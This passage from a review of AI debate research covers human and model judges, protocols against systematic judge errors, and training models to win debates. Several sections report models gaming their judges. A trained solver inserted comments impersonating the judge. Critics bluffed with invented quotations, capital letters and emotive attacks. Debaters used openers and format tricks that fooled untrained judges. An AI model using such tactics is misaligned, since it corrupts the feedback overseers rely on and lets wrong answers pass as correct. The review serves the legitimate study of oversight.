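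Across the three debate groups combined, accuracy started near 50% and rose ten points. If debate had no effect, switches to the right answer would outnumber switches to the wrong one by this much less than one time in a thousand. The gain is therefore probably real, but it is smaller than the headline figure. The final accuracy of 58.6% is far below the 84% and 88% that people reached in the hidden-text debates on QuALITY.

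Debate's advantage over consultancy is less certain. Carro and colleagues directly compare two versions of debate for human judges, but they give no equivalent test of debate against consultancy. With all three debate groups included, final accuracy differs by about ten points between debate and consultancy. Because the consultancy group was small, a gap of that size would arise by chance about one time in ten. The formats also differed in other ways. People in consultancies could question the expert, while people in debates only read a transcript, and average pay was £11.48 an hour for consultancy and £16.93 for the debate-only condition.

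The second version of debate tested whether a corrected belief carries over to a related question. After reading about the American ban, for instance, a person might have to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Anyone convinced that supersonic airliners had existed should find that question easier. The 89 people in this condition were right 50.6% of the time before the debate and 58.4% of the time on the new question afterwards, which was not significantly better than guessing.

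Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit transferred, because final accuracy differed by only 0.8 points from accuracy in ordinary debate. But the confidence interval for this difference runs from −15 to +13 points, so the benefit may have transferred completely or almost not at all.

The researchers wrote the statements themselves and did not have specialists verify them. The questions also test factual knowledge more than the ability to follow difficult reasoning, so the study does not show how debate would work on a problem that takes many steps.

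### Debate misled fewer people who were right

Both studies reported how often judges changed their answers, and the pattern is similar. These counts are also calculated from the published percentages. The debate row for Carro and colleagues combines their three groups.

| Study and format | Wrong at first, then corrected | Right at first, then misled |
|---|---|---|
| Rahman and colleagues, debate | 74 of 165 (45%) | 43 of 283 (15%) |
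| Rahman and colleagues, consultancy | 79 of 173 (46%) | 85 of 275 (31%) |
| Carro and colleagues, debate | 58 of 167 (35%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |
| Carro and colleagues, consultancy | 16 of 39 (41%) | 18 of 41 (44%) |

Debate corrected mistaken judges no more often than consultancy did. Its whole advantage came from misleading fewer judges who had been right.

A mistaken judge who meets an honest consultant hears only the case for the correct answer, and in Rahman and colleagues' study this changed the judge's mind 75% of the time. In a debate, the same judge also hears a capable model defend the mistake. But when a judge who starts out right meets a dishonest consultant, nobody defends the correct answer, and about half of those judges abandoned it. Debate weakens the honest expert's influence on mistaken judges, but it protects judges who start out right much better. Since a judge can't tell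 which consultants are honest, the benefit usually outweighs the harm.

The evidence is less reassuring if the aim is to correct firmly held errors. In Rahman and colleagues' study, debate corrected a third of the judges who were wrong but at least 70% confident, and consultancy corrected 42%, but the difference was not significant. In Carro and colleagues' study, people with a false general belief ended up right less than half the time in every condition, although debate usually moved them in the right direction. If such people were a model's only judges, a debate that left most of them wrong would still give the model mistaken feedback.

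### Confidence, discussion and votes

If judges know when they are likely to be wrong, someone else can check their doubtful answers. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a judge's stated confidence and the outcome (1 if the judge is right, 0 if not). Lower scores are better, and always reporting 50% scores 0.25. Judges scored 0.231 after debate, barely better than always reporting 50%, and a clearly worse 0.335 after consultancy. In both formats, confidence above 80% was especially unreliable.

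Carro and colleagues tried keeping only the answers that people gave with high confidence. In a pooled set of debate judgements, accuracy was 61.3% overall, 74.0% among answers with at least 75% confidence, and 75.0% among those with at least 85%. Only 27.6% of the answers met the 85% cut-off. Khan and colleagues' judges were right 94% of the time when they were at least 75% confident, so the same cut-off can be much less reliable on a different task.

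Consultancy made people more confident without making them more accurate. Average confidence rose from 57% to 73%, compared with 58% to 68% in the debate-only group.

Group discussion had a similar effect. After a debate, 127 people joined three- to ten-minute online chats with other judges, where a researcher encouraged everyone to take part. Their accuracy went from 63.0% to 62.2%, while their average confidence rose from 66% to 71%. Another 105 people each talked with two language models that argued for opposite answers. These participants didn't know who or what they were talking to. Their accuracy rose from 54.3% to 57.1%, which was not a significant change.

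Voting gave the highest accuracy. Carro and colleagues calculated the votes afterward by grouping 216 people who had already judged debates into 72 groups of three, with everyone in a group having read the same debate. A majority vote would have been right 43.1% of the time using their first answers and 62.5% using their final answers. With votes weighted by confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from first to final answers were significant (p = .028), but the two voting methods differed by only two groups out of 72.

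The gain of more than 19 points exaggerates what voting adds. If each of three independent judges is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability

*p*²(3 − 2*p*).

The result is higher than *p* when *p* is above one half and lower when it is below. At the average accuracy of the three debate groups, the formula gives about 48% before the debate and 63% afterwards. Voting slightly lowers the starting figure and raises the final one, which makes the debate seem more effective. The final accuracy was about four points higher than a typical single judge's, but voting took three times as much of people's time.

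The formula also explains why a panel can't correct a mistake that its members share by voting. In groups where most members held the false general belief, the weighted vote was right only 44.4% of the time after the debate.

### Language models with assigned beliefs

Both studies repeated their experiments with language models as judges and got different results. Rahman and colleagues gave GPT-4o profiles that matched the human judges' age, politics and views on COVID-19. It then answered correctly after 77.3% of debates, or 78.5% if the debaters also knew the profile. Without a profile it scored 69.8%, close to the human judges' 70.1%.

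The profiles did not make GPT-4o judge debates more like the people it was imitating. It agreed with the corresponding person 66.1% of the time with a profile and 67.9% without one. Two judges who were right 70% and 78% of the time would agree on about 61% of claims even if their mistakes were unrelated. The higher accuracy is therefore little evidence that simulated people can replace real ones in experiments on bias.

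Carro and colleagues tested eight models as judges. Without an assigned belief, most of them already knew the majority of the answers:

| Judge | Before debate | After debate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% | 84.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% | 96.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% | 91.3% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 74.4% | 62.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 68.2% | 58.6% |
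| Gemma-3-4B | 72.3% | 47.5% |

Only the gain for GPT-5.2 and the loss for Gemma were significant. The comparison with the human judges is uneven because they started near 50% and had much more room to improve than a model that starts at 92%, which can gain at most eight points.

The smallest models also tended to favor whichever argument came first, a bias that people may not share. Each debate appeared in two versions, one with the correct side's argument first and one with it second. Gemma was right 67.7% of the time when the correct argument came first and 27.3% when it came second. Llama's accuracy fell from 83.3% to 42.4%. For these two judges, the order of the arguments affected accuracy more than whether there had been a debate.

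To create mistaken model judges, the researchers put a true or false general belief in the model's instructions. After debate, Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% when the assigned belief was true and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% when it was false, but neither change was significant. Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy with a false belief rose from 3.5% to 20.2%. These results are hard to interpret because the instructions told each model both to answer from the assigned perspective and to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough. A judge that stuck to the false belief might have been following the first instruction rather than failing to understand the debate.

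### When debaters look for the judge's mistakes

The experiments measure how often judges err on questions that researchers chose, but a debater trained to win could search for questions that judges get wrong. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019), an early theoretical study, distinguishes a judge who is imperfect in predictable ways from one whom debaters manipulate, for instance by finding the human equivalent of a software bug. Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues, in *AI alignment is a human problem*, list biased judgement as one of five bottlenecks in human supervision and argue that researchers have studied it remarkably little.

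*Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight*, a post from the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), presents the problem mathematically. A long debate eventually reduces to small questions that a person answers. Asking repeatedly can average out the person's errors if they are random, but not if the person always gets a certain kind of question wrong. In that case, the debate has to reach its conclusion through other questions.

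Suppose people are wrong on at most a fraction ε of questions, but nobody knows which. In the proposed protocol, Alice tries to prove a statement and Bob tries to refute it. Bob may overrule the human's answers on any set of questions that makes up no more than ε of the total. If both play perfectly, Alice can win only if her argument holds no matter which answers within that limit are wrong.

The full list of Bob's choices would be too long to write out, so the protocol freezes a copy of Bob at the start and asks it about each question as it comes up. Testing the copy on a random sample shows whether it overrules too often. The copy would have to anticipate much of the debate, and UK AISI has no complete solution to this problem.

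A deeper difficulty is that the error rate depends on what "all questions" means, so a low average does not make a debate safe. If people are wrong on 1% of ordinary questions, and a debate relies on 20 questions drawn at random, there is an 82% chance that all 20 answers are right. But trained debaters don't draw questions at random. They may steer towards strange cases that almost never come up in ordinary life, and all 20 could fall within the 1%.

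A commenter asked how anyone could measure ε for questions with no known answers. The reply was that larger teams with more time and expertise could provide better answers for comparison, or that developers could raise ε until the protocol stopped being useful and then lower it a little. The commenter also pointed out that the questions relevant to any one topic are a tiny fraction of all questions, so if Bob can choose his set after seeing the topic, he could overrule every relevant answer, and Alice could not prove even a true statement.

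Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026) call the exploitation of a judge's errors "judge hacking". As Carro and colleagues summarise their argument, systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and a diverse jury might reduce the risk. A debater facing a jury has to find a weakness that most members share, rather than one judge's weakness, and shared weaknesses should be rarer if the members' backgrounds and beliefs differ.

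Carro and colleagues' experiments with panels of models fit this prediction in part. Panels containing only copies of Claude Sonnet 4 gained nothing from discussion, and forcing three copies to agree lowered accuracy from 49.0% to 44.0%. In free discussion among three copies, 25% of the members in the minority changed their answer, compared with 8% of those in the majority. When the panel had to agree, 54% of minority members gave way, and those who were right were no less likely to do so. Discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3% in panels of seven drawn from several models. Those panels also had varied demographic profiles, so the experiment can't show which kind of diversity helped. Increasing the size of a panel from three to seven made no significant difference.

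None of these panels faced a debater that was trying to exploit its weaknesses. Claude Opus 4.5 argued for statements the researchers had assigned and had no information about the judges' beliefs. A panel that does well under those conditions could still fail against a debater that had learned, over many debates, which mistakes its members shared.

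## Training models to win debates

The 2018 proposal described debate as a way to train AI systems, with the judge's verdicts as the reward. Most experiments since then have tested only whether a judge can pick the right side when the debaters are people or models following written instructions. Neither kind of debater has had much chance to learn which arguments win. Best-of-N sampling goes a little further, but it can only select arguments that the model was already fairly likely to write. Training over thousands of debates can make a model routinely use a tactic it once used rarely, whether that is finding the decisive quotation or fooling the judge.

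In his 2023 talk, Bowman described a training setup in which a person judges debates between two better-informed models. Reinforcement learning rewards each model according to the judge's confidence in its answer, and the judge learns after each question whether the verdict was right. In the published training studies, a language model was the judge instead. Radhakrishnan's inconclusive trial at Anthropic had already used reinforcement learning to train Claude 2 as a debater.

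### Self-play at NYU

The first clear gain in judge accuracy came from NYU, in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (Arnesen, Rein and Michael, 2024). The study used two-turn, hidden-text debates on hard QuALITY questions. Both debaters were copies of one model, an 8-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3, which was small even for 2024. The researchers first trained it to imitate 2,574 speeches, 564 from the people who had debated at NYU in 2023 and the rest from Khan and colleagues' GPT-4-Turbo debaters.

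The judge for the new debates was a copy of GPT-4-Turbo that the researchers fine-tuned on human verdicts about 1,611 transcripts from the same two studies. Before fine-tuning, it sided with consultants 72% of the time, although consultants defend the correct answer only half the time. Earlier in the project, the team had found two ways to trick an untrained judge. A dishonest debater could begin and end its speech by restating the question with its own answer, or could finish by copying the format in which the judge announces a winner. Each trick raised the judge's error rate by ten percentage points. After fine-tuning, neither had any effect.

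Training worked as follows:

1. A program picks a question and one side. The debater on that side writes two versions of its opening speech, and the opponent writes one.
2. Each version starts a separate debate. In both, the chosen debater writes two versions of its second speech, which makes four complete debates.
3. The judge reads all four and gives its confidence that the chosen debater is right.
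4. A second speech scores the judge's confidence in the debate that contains it. An opening speech scores the average of the two debates that grew out of it.

This produces three pairs of speeches to compare for each side of a question. The researchers collected 7,512 pairs from 1,252 questions, then another 7,512 from the improved model.

The model learned from these pairs through a variant of direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that makes a model more likely to write the better of two texts. Ordinary DPO records only which text was better. Arnesen and colleagues also used the size of the difference. If two speeches score C₀ and C₁, the model should prefer the first with probability

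P = σ(7(C₀ − C₁)),

where σ turns log-odds into a probability. The model's actual preference is

Q = σ(0.5(ln(π(y₀)/π₀(y₀)) − ln(π(y₁)/π₀(y₁)))).

Here π(y) is the probability that the model in training would write speech y, and π₀(y) is the same probability before DPO began. Training moves Q towards P and also slightly encourages the model to write the better speech.

Suppose one speech leaves the judge 80% confident and the other 60%. P is then about 0.80, and Q matches P once training has raised the odds of the first speech relative to the second about 16-fold. If the judge's confidence is instead 61% and 60%, P is 0.52 and the odds need to rise by 15%, whereas ordinary DPO would treat the two cases alike.

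The researchers also tried using the logarithm of the judge's confidence as the reward, as NYU had done with its human debaters in 2023. The resulting model won only 41% of its debates against a model rewarded with the confidence itself.

Training raised the model's win rate against other versions of itself from 31% to 67%. The judge's accuracy rose by four percentage points, although the judge had no further training and nobody told the debaters which answers were correct. Consultants trained by the same method persuaded the judge about half the time, up from 36%, but their training did not make the judge more accurate.

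The paper reports p < 10⁻⁶ for the four-point gain, which looks too strong. Four points is about 17 of the 433 test questions. Even if 17 verdicts had changed from wrong to right and none had changed back, chance would produce that result more often than once in a million times. The test must therefore count several debates per question, and these are not independent. The gain is probably real, but the evidence for it is weaker than the p-value suggests.

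### Hearing both sides or hearing them argue

In ordinary consultancy, the judge hears only one side, and nobody rebuts it. If judges do better with debate, either difference could be the reason. Arnesen and colleagues added two new kinds of consultancy to separate the effects of these differences. The accuracies below are averages over all stages of training.

| Format | What the judge sees | Judge accuracy |
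|---|---|---|
| Single consultancy | One consultant's case | 68% |
| Ensembled consultancy | A consultant's case for each answer, judged separately and then averaged | 72% |
| Double consultancy | Both consultants' cases together, though neither consultant has seen the other's | 75% |
| Debate | Both debaters' cases, with replies in the second turn | 77% |

Giving the judge a case for each answer raised accuracy by four points, and showing the two cases together raised it by another three. The remaining two points came from everything else that distinguishes debate, including rebuttal, which the original proposal treated as the main reason debate should work. The researchers also trained separate models for one-turn debates, where neither debater can reply, and the judge was just as accurate with those.

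One transcript suggests why the replies added so little. The judge had to decide whether a family in a story is travelling together to colonise new planets as missionaries or to make money. Each debater began its second speech by saying that the other's argument rested on "a misinterpretation" of a character's words. Because both sides made the same accusation, a judge who couldn't read the story could learn almost nothing from it.

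Facing an opponent may still matter during training. In a one-turn debate, the judge sees one speech for each answer, and neither model has read the other's speech. A one-turn double consultancy looks the same to the judge, so any difference in accuracy must come from how the models learned. There was no difference at the start of training. In the second half of training, every version of the debate model led to more accurate verdicts than every version of the consultant, and the difference was significant for all but the last version of the consultant. The team's preliminary experiments, however, used one-turn debates among 16 debaters, most of which had not gone through DPO, and found that accuracy rose with skill about equally in debate and double consultancy.

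The two kinds of training also had different effects on how the models quoted the story. By the end, the debaters quoted 96% more words than at the start. The consultants quoted 70% fewer, though this figure is very noisy, and 98% of what they quoted in their second speeches repeated their first. Consultants have no opponent whose quotations would make an unsupported assertion look weak.

The consultants seem to have learned what worked on one particular judge. The correlation between win rates under that judge and under an untrained GPT-4o was 0.51 for the consultants, compared with 0.98 for the debaters.

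The most useful result for oversight is that debate's small advantage over double consultancy came almost entirely from questions the model itself would get wrong. The researchers asked the debate model, before DPO, which answer it would rather defend, and it chose correctly 66% of the time. Where it chose wrongly, the judge still reached the correct answer after 65.7% of debates, compared with 62.0% of double consultancies and 56.7% of single ones. Where it chose correctly, debate and double consultancy were almost equal, at 82.5% and 82.2%.

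### Better labels from a weak supervisor

The NYU model learned to defend whichever answer it was assigned. A developer wants a model that gives good answers, and debate can help by improving the labels or rewards the model learns from.

Lang, Huang and Li (2025) of Alibaba, in *Debate Helps Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used debates to help train weak supervisors for a stronger model. In weak-to-strong generalization, a strong model is trained on a weaker model's labels, in the hope that it will learn the task without copying all the weaker model's mistakes. Two copies of Qwen-14B argued for three turns over whether an answer was correct. The researchers added the transcripts to the questions and trained four smaller Qwen-7B models on these and the correct labels, using a different set of debates for each model. The four models then labelled new questions, and the researchers trained Qwen-14B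 on the average of their labels. They did not train the debaters to win or have people judge the debates.

The table shows test accuracy in percent. The middle three columns are all for the 14B model and differ only in who labelled its training questions.

| Dataset | 7B model alone | Labels from one 7B model, no debates | One 7B model with debates | Four 7B models with debates | 14B model trained on correct labels |
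|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ | 90.0 | 91.5 | 91.7 | 92.6 | 93.4 |
| BoolQ | 86.0 | 88.0 | 88.2 | 88.7 | 89.9 |
| CosmosQA | 87.5 | 88.2 | 88.4 | 88.8 | 89.8 |
| AnthropicHH | 48.8 | 49.5 | 49.5 | 50.2 | 50.8 |

Lang and colleagues emphasise how much of the gap between the first and last columns each method closes. On SciQ, a set of science questions, this share rises from 44% without debates to 76% with four supervisors, but the gap is only 3.4 points. On AnthropicHH the gap is two points, and every accuracy is within about a point of the 50% expected from guessing, so closing 70% of that gap means very little.

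The debates themselves may also have contributed little to the gain in accuracy. With one supervisor, adding debates raised accuracy by at most 0.2 points. Most of the gain came from averaging four supervisors that had read different debates, and the paper does not report results for four supervisors without debates.

Elasky and colleagues' experiments with a critic who is free to agree, published in May 2026, also bear on the quality of rewards. They trained no model and used no human judges, but a developer could use the weak judge's verdicts as rewards. On the three pairs of models where the critic helped, it lowered the judge's approval rate for wrong solutions by 7 to 10 percentage points and left the rate for correct solutions about the same. Elasky and colleagues consider approving a wrong solution the more important error, because rewarding it teaches a model that bad reasoning is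 acceptable, while rejecting a correct solution only withholds a reward.

Rebuttals again made no difference. On those three pairs, the judge gave the same verdict with and without rebuttals 94% to 99% of the time. A second consultant did not make up for the lack of a critic, although double consultancy had come close to debate at NYU. This is probably because the tasks differ. On a QuALITY question, a second consultant brings passages the judge has not seen, but on a programming problem where nothing is hidden, it mainly adds more advocacy.

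The team has explained its split results in two ways. The May paper attributes the split to the critic's advantage over the judge and the judge's habit of checking, and finds that the judge's raw ability does not predict the outcome. A June revision of *When does debate help a weak judge?*, which adds a mathematics task, instead proposes that the judge must reach a minimum level of ability. Five pairs of models are too few to decide between these explanations.

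### Rewards from a judge that can be fooled

Better labels do not guarantee a better model. When labels are used as rewards, training can push the model toward answers that earn rewards they don't deserve. This is called reward hacking, and it is a particular danger in reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF), where a language model's verdicts replace human ratings. *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?* (2026) reports that models judging mathematics without special preparation are easy to exploit in this way.

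In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) tested whether a debate opponent could prevent reward hacking. Kenton had led the company's 2024 tests of debate with weaker models as judges. The team trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. The judge was the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which was not trained and solved about 67% of the problems by itself. The trained model began slightly below 67% and soon passed it.

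In the baseline, the model writes a solution, and the judge votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The model's reward is the share of favourable votes. In the debate condition, a critic reads the solution first and writes a short argument against it, and the judge sees both. If six of the eight votes favour the solution, the solver earns 0.75 and the critic 0.25. One model plays both roles and learns from both. In these two conditions, the researchers used the known correct answers only to measure progress. A third condition rewarded correct answers directly and showed roughly how much improvement was possible.

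Without a critic, the reward kept rising while accuracy peaked and then fell. The model had learned to insert comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. Less than a third of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments, and later almost all did. The judge's written assessments shrank from 3,000 words to 500 and became superficial.

With a critic, accuracy levelled off at its peak and stayed there.

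| Reward | Peak accuracy on new problems |
|---|---|
| Judge alone | 72.6% |
| Judge with critic | 74.7% |
| Correct answers | 77.3% |

The critic closed about 45% of the gap between the judge's rewards and the correct answers. The researchers estimate a 99.9% probability that debate has the higher peak, but concede that this is too confident because their calculation treats repeated attempts at one problem as independent. They also ran the third condition only once, so the 45% figure is rough.

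The stable accuracy matters more than the extra two points. On a task with no known answers, a developer can't tell when accuracy peaks and so can't stop training at that point.

To measure how well the judge was doing, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation coefficient. Let *a* be the number of correct solutions the judge approves, *b* the number of wrong ones it rejects, *c* the number of wrong ones it approves and *d* the number of correct ones it rejects. The coefficient is

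(*ab* − *cd*) / √((*a* + *c*)(*a* + *d*)(*b* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)).

The Matthews correlation coefficient is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no relation to the truth. Suppose that 75 of 100 solutions are correct, and the judge approves 70 of those and 10 of the 25 wrong ones. Its coefficient is 0.58. If the solver learns to fool the judge into approving 22 wrong solutions, while the judge also approves 74 correct ones, the judge's accuracy falls only from 85% to 77%, but its coefficient drops to 0.24. In the experiment, the judge's coefficient declined steadily in the baseline and held up much longer in debate.

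The researchers also tried simpler remedies. When they showed the judge two solutions and asked which was better, hacking happened faster. When they asked the solver to write in short numbered steps, peak accuracy fell. They also tried training on only a fifth of the problems. A model rewarded for correct answers then improved much less on new problems, but when the judge gave the rewards, the gains in reward carried over better. A weakness in the judge may be the same on every problem, while mathematical skill is more specific. If so, training on a few problems where the judge is easy to fool could spoil a model's behaviour on many others.

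Another test began with a solver instructed to give wrong final answers. At first it did so, and sometimes wrote that it was supposed to answer wrongly. During reinforcement learning it soon stopped following the instruction, because solving the problem properly was an easier way to win. Kenton and colleagues call this a mild test, since an instruction is easier to unlearn than a habit acquired in training.

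### Critics that fool the judge

The critic can also exploit the judge. In preliminary runs with no limit on the length of criticism, the critic wrote more and more and won almost every debate, evidently because the judge favored longer criticism, and accuracy collapsed. The main experiments therefore limited criticism to between 50 and 150 words, although a subtle error may take more than 150 words to explain. Kenton and colleagues think that in debate training the players will end up hacking the judge by default unless developers restrict them in some such way.

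Another team, working at the same time, also used competition mathematics, with debaters built on a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model and a weaker judge, Llama 3.1 8B. The solver's accuracy rose during training and finished between that of a solver alone and that of a solver rewarded for correct answers. But in the longer version of the debate, the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in strong, emotive language. It often agreed with the solver at first, then attacked the solution in its final speech, when the solver could no longer reply.

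Accuracy kept rising even so. This kind of reinforcement learning compares several attempts at the same problem, so a judge that is far too harsh can still provide a useful training signal if it is less harsh on correct attempts. The results come from a single random seed, and the team had worked harder on the instructions for debate than on those for the solver alone. Kenton and colleagues add that the Qwen model could solve most of these problems before training, and they think this is why the team handicapped it by limiting the length of its reasoning.

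Whether a dishonest critic matters depends on how developers use it. Brown-Cohen and Kenton, in a blog post also called *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, explain that they keep only the solver's first answer and discard the rest of the debate. They compare the critic to a motivated defence attorney, who argues the case whether or not the client is guilty. On this view, the critic may lie as long as its attacks force the solver to write better solutions. They were still disappointed that the critic, while pointing out real mistakes, also wrote in capitals and declared flaws catastrophic and irrefutable. Telling it to be an "Honest Broker" who confirms correct solutions made no lasting difference, because training rewarded it only for defeating solutions.

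The critic seems to have had trouble persuading the judge of the truth. In a side experiment, the researchers rewarded it for leading the judge to the right verdict. The critic improved slowly, although one rewarded only for classifying solutions learned to do so reasonably well. The model could recognise wrong solutions, so the difficulty was convincing a judge that was either slow to change its verdict or inconsistent.

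Letting the solver reply to the critic helped only when the judge was very weak. To weaken the judge, the researchers stopped it from reasoning before its verdict and limited its response to fewer than 50 words. The critic then learned to bluff, inventing quotations from the solution and claiming that the solver had misread the problem. The solver's replies kept the judge's verdicts more reliable and nearly restored the accuracy that the normal judge had produced without replies. Replies did not help the normal judge. They had also made little difference at NYU and in Elasky and colleagues' experiments, but the critics there had not trained against a judge this easy to bluff.

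It remains unclear how much the critic needs to learn. Kenton and colleagues found that a fixed critic gave no better results than no critic, and concluded that the critic has to train alongside the solver. They also cite a study that used best-of-N sampling instead of training, in which adding a critic improved accuracy but optimising the critic improved it little further.

### The missing human judge

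These mathematics experiments used no human judges. Brown-Cohen and Kenton expect this to be normal in practice, because one attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens (the fragments of words that models process), and no person could read it quickly enough to supply a reward. They think people should design the rules of debate, check samples of the results and revise the rules, while today's models judge the next generation.

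That plan depends on model judges benefiting from debate. Carro and colleagues warn against relying on this, because debate gave the weaker models they tested little help in most settings. Kenton and colleagues' results are more encouraging, but they measured something different. Carro and colleagues tested whether a judge with an opinion would correct it after one debate. In the mathematics experiments, the critic only had to ensure that exploiting the judge's errors wasn't the easiest thing for the solver to learn. Mathematics also gives a judge definite steps to check. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that persuasive but wrong arguments may be much harder to detect on questions of judgement.

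Human judges might resist the capital letters and fake verdicts that fooled these models, but might fall for other tricks. Training debaters directly on human verdicts would be slow and expensive. A smaller experiment could take debaters already trained against a model judge and show people their debates from before and after training. The NYU team came closest, using a judge model that had learned from human verdicts, but it tested its trained debaters only on other models.

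## How the researchers and methods moved from NYU to Anthropic and elsewhere

Samuel Bowman was the main link between the NYU debates and Anthropic's research on oversight. He was an NYU professor when the group's first debate study came out in April 2022, and he went on research leave that summer. Bowman wrote on an older version of his university page that he was spending most of the leave leading a research group at Anthropic. He continued to advise research at NYU but accepted no new students. He listed both NYU and Anthropic as affiliations in the 2023 paper on human debates by Michael and colleagues.

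Anthropic's main advantage was its models, which were close to the best then available and already trained to hold a helpful conversation. Bowman used one for the sandwiching experiment that appeared in November.

Bowman was meanwhile organising a new AI safety group, the NYU Alignment Research Group. The group describes its work as empirical research on language models, aimed at longer-term concerns about deploying highly capable AI systems. People in and around the group produced both the 2023 debates and the science questions in GPQA.

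Debate also reached Anthropic independently of NYU. Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the 2018 proposal with two others, co-founded the company. Amanda Askell, who had worked on debate at OpenAI and co-wrote the 2019 paper proposing experiments on people, joined it. Both also co-wrote the sandwiching paper with Bowman and others. Anthropic therefore already employed people who had helped to invent debate, and the NYU group added experience of testing it on human judges.

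### The agenda Bowman and Lanham wrote

In early 2023, Bowman and Tamera Lanham of Anthropic wrote a working agenda for research on debate. It aimed to let a less capable judge learn anything that a more capable debater could fully justify. The slides for Bowman's talk that December credit the agenda to Anthropic, while Anthropic's progress update calls it a joint Anthropic–NYU draft.

Bowman and Lanham kept the usual arrangement of two models arguing before a judge but prescribed no structure for the debate. The debaters and judge train together, so the debaters learn what convinces the judge while the judge learns which standards of argument lead to accurate verdicts.

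Debaters have to support factual claims with evidence the judge can check, such as the quotations from QuALITY stories. In his talk, Bowman mentioned two other kinds of evidence, links to scientific papers and computer code that the judge can run.

Bowman also wanted judges to leave a debate undecided, at 50%, if neither side had made a complete case, even when one debater had been clearer, more cooperative and better at answering objections. He preferred a method that settles fewer questions but is right when it does settle them. Allowing judges to abstain was also the agenda's way of handling obfuscated arguments, because a judge who can abstain doesn't have to accept one.

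Bowman said the approach doesn't work for questions where the simplest argument for the correct answer is too complex for any human judge. The 2018 proposal had aimed to settle some of these questions too.

An audience member asked why the researchers didn't copy peer review, in which authors defend claims they believe and a reviewer looks for faults. Bowman replied that peer review relies on people meaning what they argue, and he didn't want to assume that language models do. He thought a criminal trial was a closer comparison, because everyone's motives there are somewhat suspect.

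NYU and Anthropic each tested part of this agenda in 2023.

| Part of the agenda | NYU | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Judge | People, who learned the correct answer after each debate | Claude 2, trained on correct answers |
| Debaters | People, or GPT-4 following instructions | Claude 2, trained to win against a copy of itself |
| Exchange | As many rounds as the judge wanted | One statement from each side |
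| Undecided debates | Judge could finish at 50% | Judge had to choose |

The agenda aimed to combine trained debaters with human judges, but neither project did so. Anthropic listed human judges among its next steps, along with debates between people and models. It also proposed a stricter test of the judge, in which researchers would train the debaters and the judge on several tasks, stop training the judge, and then let the debaters practise on a new task. If debate works, the judge's answers on the new task should become reliable as the debaters improve.

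The Anthropic trial had already shown why the judge should be trained too. Early on, the debater learned to open its case for a wrong answer by conceding that the correct one might look right "at first glance". This opening worked well on the judge, so the debater used it habitually. Training the judge alongside the debater solved the problem.

### Who joined Anthropic and who did not

Like Bowman, Ethan Perez moved from NYU to Anthropic. He co-wrote the single-turn debate study at NYU and, a few months later, Anthropic's sandwiching paper. In December 2022 he was first author of an Anthropic paper that documented sycophancy in language models. Michael and colleagues cited it the following year as evidence that training on human approval can go wrong.

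Akbir Khan came from University College London, where he studied systems of several interacting agents as a doctoral student. By the time he wrote the profile *Akbir Khan* for MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, he had joined Anthropic's technical staff and was studying scalable oversight. The profile mentions the best paper award from July 2024, so he wrote it after the main experiments. Khan, John Hughes and Dan Valentine had already advised on Anthropic's 2023 trial, according to its acknowledgements.

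The researchers who did most of the work on the NYU debates went elsewhere:

- **Alicia Parrish**, first author of both 2022 studies, finished a doctorate at NYU and became a research scientist at Google. The Org's *Alicia Parrish*, a page on a site that compiles staff profiles, dates the move to September 2022, a month before the two-turn study appeared. The publications that Google Research's *Alicia Vail Parrish* lists include work on bias in medical language models and on how different people perceive the safety of chatbot conversations.
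- **Julian Michael**, first author of the 2023 study, was a postdoctoral researcher at NYU. By April 2025 he headed the safety and evaluation laboratory at Scale AI, a company that supplies training data, as the Singapore Conference on AI's *Julian MICHAEL* (2025) records. He later moved to Meta to work on safety, evaluation and alignment. On his own page, Michael still describes himself as especially interested in debate.
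- **David Rein** had been an early employee of the AI company Cohere, and listed both it and NYU in 2023. In January 2026 the podcast AXRP, in episode *47* (2026), interviewed him as a researcher at METR, which evaluates AI systems. His work there measures the length of tasks that models can complete. METR's founder is Beth Barnes, who had led OpenAI's physics debates.
- **Samuel Arnesen**, who led the study that trained models to debate, was at NYU when it came out in September 2024.

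Only part of the NYU group moved to Anthropic. The programme's senior researcher and a co-author of its first debate study went, but the NYU debate papers' first authors did not.

The group still exists, but its leadership is unclear from the outside. Bowman writes on his current page that he led it in 2022–24, and a later copy of his biography at the Foresight Institute, *Samuel Bowman*, refers to when he "was active at NYU". But when NYU (2026) announced a $25,000 gift from Microsoft in July, it named him as one of the group's three leaders, with He He and Mengye Ren. Bowman remains an associate professor on leave, so the announcement may reflect his formal position more than his daily work. The gift supports the group's research on language models in general, and the announcement does not mention debate.

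### The materials that other teams reused

The QuALITY dataset was used most widely, supplying questions for NYU's written and live debates, Anthropic's sandwiching experiment and Claude 2 trial, Khan's experiments, and some of Google DeepMind's tests. Because they share this source, the results are less independent than they seem from a list of institutions. If debate works unusually well for stories with quotable evidence, every team that used QuALITY would see the same benefit.

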